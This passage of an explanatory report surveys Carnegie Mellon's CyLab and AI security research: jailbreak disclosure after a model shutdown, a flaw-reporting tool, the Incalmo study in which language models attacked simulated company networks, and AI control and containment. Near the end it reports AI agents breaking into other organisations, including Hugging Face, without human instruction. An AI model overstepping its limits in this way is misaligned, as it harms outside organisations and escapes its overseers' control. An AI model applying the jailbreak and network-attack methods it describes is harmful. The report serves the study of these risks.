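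They are more optimistic than Google about repairs, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. If they are right, the case for giving developers a few weeks' notice is stronger than it was in 2023, because developers can do more with the time.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, a jailbreak that its finders had not released to the public led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5, a leading model. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

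According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all launches of leading models.

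Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and most of the public detail comes from the company. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter, which suggests the problem was manageable.

In 2023, researchers published a method for breaking several leading chatbots, and the companies responded with press statements. In 2026, a much narrower jailbreak led to a shutdown of more than two weeks. A stronger reaction was reasonable in principle because models had become far more capable at hacking, but the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

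Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The proposal deals with cyberattacks, but it also helps explain the 2023 dispute. The strings worked on many kinds of request but probably gave users little they couldn't find elsewhere. Publishing them with the code made the attack easier to obtain and use, which would raise its score on the last two criteria.

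Anthropic also opened a reporting channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The company kept its stricter terms for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does.

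### FLARE-AI

A new reporting tool, FLARE-AI, addresses the problem of reaching every affected company. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented a call by 34 authors for better protection of outside researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts to design the tool. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. They cite the 2023 jailbreak paper as an example of why sharing matters, since one flaw can affect many models.

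FLARE-AI has a single form with six required fields. It turns the answers into a standard report that computers can read, and suggests which developers, government agencies and flaw databases should receive it. The person reporting the flaw decides where to send the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone.

Carnegie Mellon's part in FLARE-AI came from the SEI, not CyLab. Two of the paper's 18 authors, Gregory Strom and Lauren McIlvenny, work there. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the university describes both as advisers and credits Strom with the technical work that connects the tool to CERT/CC's reporting system. Staff at CERT/CC and the SEI's AI security incident response team, which the university announced in November 2023, can then review a report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

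When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Companies don't have to take part or fix the flaws reported to them. The tool could have spared the 2023 researchers from contacting each company separately, but they would still have had to decide how long to wait before publishing and whether to release the code. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether the tool increases reporting or improves coordination between companies.

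## How CyLab compares with other academic groups

Academic groups that work on AI safety expect danger from different sources. Security researchers mostly study people who attack or misuse a model. Others worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, even if nobody is attacking it.

CyLab belongs mainly with the security researchers. The eyeglasses, the poisoned training data and the jailbreaks all involve a human attacker, and CyLab's newer work on AI and hacking has a similar focus. Bauer runs several CyLab projects with Vyas Sekar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering. In *Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, they present CyLab as helping the United States protect its critical infrastructure and stay ahead of its adversaries.

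### Four other groups

| Group | Main threat studied | Typical output | Funding and company ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyLab | Human attackers | Attacks, defences, tools, studies of users | Government grants, corporate partners, spin-off companies |
| Florian Tramèr's group, ETH Zurich | Human attackers | Attacks, benchmarks, tests of defences | Public university; joint papers with Google DeepMind |
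| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Misaligned models | Theory and experiments | Largely philanthropic; former members at AI companies |
| Security researchers at Berkeley | Human attackers | Attacks, defences, benchmarks | Public university; spin-off companies |
| Mila, Montreal | Both | Machine-learning research of all kinds | Canadian and Quebec governments, corporate partners |

Tramèr's group is the closest match to the CyLab researchers who study language models. It produced the critique of jailbreak research by Rando and colleagues, and in 2024 it helped create AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the emails and other material it reads. The group is much smaller than CyLab and focuses on machine learning.

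The University of California, Berkeley, has strong groups on both sides of the divide. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. Its best-known idea is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. The machine has to learn them from what the person does, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person switch it off.

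Berkeley's security researchers work more like CyLab's. David Wagner supervised Carlini's doctorate, and in 2017 the two broke a leading defence against adversarial examples. Dawn Song, who taught at Carnegie Mellon before moving to Berkeley, helped build CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. She also co-founded Virtue AI, a security company that sells to some of the same customers as Gray Swan, so Berkeley has the same conflict of interest as Carnegie Mellon.

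Some researchers have worked on both sides of the divide. Gleave of FAR.AI did his PhD under Russell, and his research there included attacks on game-playing programs, using other programs trained to defeat them by behaving strangely.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded Mila and is now its scientific adviser, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026). He is among the most prominent scientists warning about misaligned models, and in 2025 he launched a separate nonprofit, LawZero, to work on the problem. Most of Mila's researchers study other things, so his views are a poor guide to its research.

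Paper and citation counts don't help much in ranking these groups. CSRankings, a widely used count of papers at selective computer-science conferences, credits professors' papers to the university that employs them. It can compare Carnegie Mellon with Berkeley, but it has no entry for CyLab. It would also omit most of the 2023 jailbreak paper's authors, since only Kolter and Fredrikson were professors. Citation counts favour groups that build tools others test against, even if the original results turn out to be unreliable.

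### The Equifax study

Unlike most machine-learning groups, CyLab, as a general security institute, has people who know how attackers move through ordinary computer networks. The best example of this expertise in its AI research is a study of whether language models can move through networks as attackers do.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could attack simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. One replicated the network at Equifax, a credit-reporting firm where a 2017 breach exposed the personal data of nearly 150 million Americans. Models working through existing attack systems almost always failed. The researchers then built a toolkit, also called Incalmo, that let a model plan the attack in broad steps while more conventional software handled the details.

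With the toolkit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of 40 networks. The best earlier system did so in 3. Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost no more than $15. As with jailbreaks, one success in five attempts was enough to count, which raises the attacker's score. But the toolkit worked on all five attempts in 28 networks, so luck doesn't explain the result. It captured everything of value in only nine networks.

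The toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. On a sample of ten networks, small models using it did better than large models without it. When the researchers took away the broad steps, none of the ten models they tested could break into any of those networks.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only publicly known flaws. The researchers had to design the networks largely from public information because companies keep the details of their networks secret. Anthropic, describing an earlier version of the study that used ten networks, said the team had built some of the tools with those networks in mind. Brian Singer, the doctoral student who led the project, told CyLab that "we do not have something that could just autonomously attack the internet".

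Newer models soon needed less help. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the simulated personal data from the Equifax replica with standard tools. Anthropic reported that the model succeeded in two of five attempts and that, without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. The Equifax result weakened the study's claim that models need a special toolkit, but the test networks remained useful for measuring how fast models were improving.

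According to CyLab, AI companies were already using the study in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for one, has a section on the Incalmo networks. This is a more direct link to company testing than anyone has shown for the 2023 jailbreak paper. It is weaker evidence of CyLab's influence on the wider industry, because Keane Lucas, a CyLab alumnus who co-wrote the study, works at Anthropic.

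### The Cyber Autonomy Initiative

Bauer and Sekar also direct CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Initiative, which studies AI systems that attack and defend networks with little human help. Amazon joined as a founding sponsor in September 2026. The initiative's central project is the Cyber Autonomy Arena, where, according to CyLab (2026), researchers will be able to run complete attack and defence systems against each other. That would fill the largest gap in the Equifax study, which had no defenders. The initiative also covers the computing systems that autonomous defence needs and how people and AI can work together.

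CyLab expects to release the technology as open source. Companies could contribute attacks, defences and data, or adapt parts of it privately for their own networks. A shared arena suits a large institute with many partners, because a single professor's group would struggle to maintain one for years.

### SafetyNudges and DecompBench

Carnegie Mellon does a good deal of AI safety work outside CyLab. In November 2026 the university announced two tools. In *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, Williams (2026) credits them to researchers at the university's Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation helped fund both.

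SafetyNudges is a free Chrome extension that monitors a user's conversations with chatbots. It adds a warning when, for example, a chatbot talks as if it had human feelings or gives advice about medication. It doesn't block the answer, and users can adjust its sensitivity. The danger it addresses comes from the chatbot's ordinary behaviour and the user's trust in it, with no attacker involved.

DecompBench deals with attackers who split a forbidden task into smaller requests and spread them across several queries or AI agents. Filters that judge each request separately can miss the larger task. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania had argued at a November 2025 seminar that a determined attacker could make such requests indistinguishable from innocent ones.

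There is no good evidence that CyLab took part in either project as an institute, so the tools are better described as Carnegie Mellon's. Sauvik Das, who comments on SafetyNudges in the announcement, studies how to help ordinary people make safe decisions, which is also one of CyLab's long-standing subjects. But crediting CyLab because of this shared interest would repeat the confusion over the 2023 jailbreak paper.

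### Security research and misaligned models

Some people who worry about misalignment think security researchers overlook it. The seminar where Wong spoke is some evidence for this view. Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues report in *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* that its first two themes were whether an adversary could make a model behave incorrectly and whether an adversary could use it to violate people's privacy. The third theme, wider effects on society, left more room for other dangers.

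Bauer's talk there was typical of the security approach. He showed that swapping a few words in a prompt for synonyms could make a model up to 78% more likely to mention a chosen brand, country or political group, and that users didn't notice the change. This is a real threat, but it requires an attacker who wants to manipulate the user. A research programme that always assumes an attacker can miss harm that a model causes without one.

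In the summer of 2026, several AI models broke into other organisations. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no human had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported break-ins by their own models, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Security researchers can read the same incidents as a failure of basic precautions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false, so Claude may have believed it was attacking a practice target. If so, the open connection was a bigger problem than Claude's goals. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented the break-ins whatever those goals were.

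This is good evidence that AI companies neglected ordinary security, but it doesn't show that academic safety researchers did. Some safety researchers have borrowed heavily from security. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, helped develop an approach called AI control, in which researchers treat the model itself as a possible adversary and consider which safeguards would still work if it were hostile.

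In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which calls for more work on both problems. They want developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and containment and to keep a record of models that escape. Companies would have to report every escape to this body, and the details would eventually become public.

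The letter's most useful argument is that containing models and predicting their behaviour are connected problems. The less confidently developers can predict a model's behaviour, the less freedom they should give it. Disconnecting a model from the internet works well for tests, but most commercial agents need internet access to be useful, so containment can't replace research into what models will do once they have it. CyLab is better equipped to work on containment than on prediction.

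At least seven Carnegie Mellon researchers signed the letter. They include CyLab's director, Lorrie Cranor, and CyLab members Bauer, Nicolas Christin and Giulia Fanti. The other three are Ehab Al-Shaer, Fernando Diaz and Mohamed Farag. All signed as individuals, so the letter isn't a CyLab position, but the director's signature suggests concern about misaligned models among the institute's leadership.

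### Company sponsorship

According to CyLab, Amazon's support for the Cyber Autonomy Initiative allows the company to work directly with CyLab's researchers, offer its views on the direction of the research and take part in technical advisory work. Amazon sells cloud computing and security services and is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in how the Arena measures success and in which models do well there.

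Amazon was also a founding sponsor of CyLab's Future Enterprise Security Initiative, which supported the students who worked on the Equifax study. Some of Amazon's money may therefore have helped pay for the study, which examined Anthropic's models and had an Anthropic employee among its authors. CyLab says Anthropic provided advice and free use of its models but didn't fund the study directly. Companies also fund other parts of the institute. The director's professorship is named after Bosch, and Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Siemens and four other partners paid for the university's team in a 2025 hacking competition.

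Companies' control over access to their models may limit researchers' independence more than funding does. Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's GPT-5 or "o" series models because OpenAI's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks. Such safeguards are reasonable, but they left the study without some of the strongest rivals to Anthropic's models. If companies can decide which researchers get past their safeguards, they can influence what outsiders find even if they don't fund the research.

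There is also evidence that CyLab's researchers publish findings that companies might not want published. Singer and colleagues acknowledged that their results could damage AI companies' reputations and lead to regulation that reduced the companies' profits. They warned the companies in advance, then released the toolkit and test networks for anyone to check. They accepted, as the 2023 researchers had, that attackers could use the code, but they expected defenders to benefit more.

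Seunghyun Lee, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, reported a series of flaws in the Chrome browser to Google and donated his reward to picoCTF, the university's hacking competition for students. With Google's matching donation, the gift came to $462,000. Google funds CyLab research, but people at the university have still found fault with its products. A finding that cast doubt on a sponsor's whole business would be a harder test of the university's independence, since Google had invited reports like Lee's and could repair the flaws.

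Government and charitable money helped pay for SafetyNudges and DecompBench. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers outside industry free use of a system with 80 powerful AI chips. The center has its own views about which results matter, but it doesn't sell the models being tested.

CyLab could protect the Arena's neutrality by publishing the sponsors' contributions and advice, and by giving researchers with no stake in the results the final say over how it scores attacks and defences.
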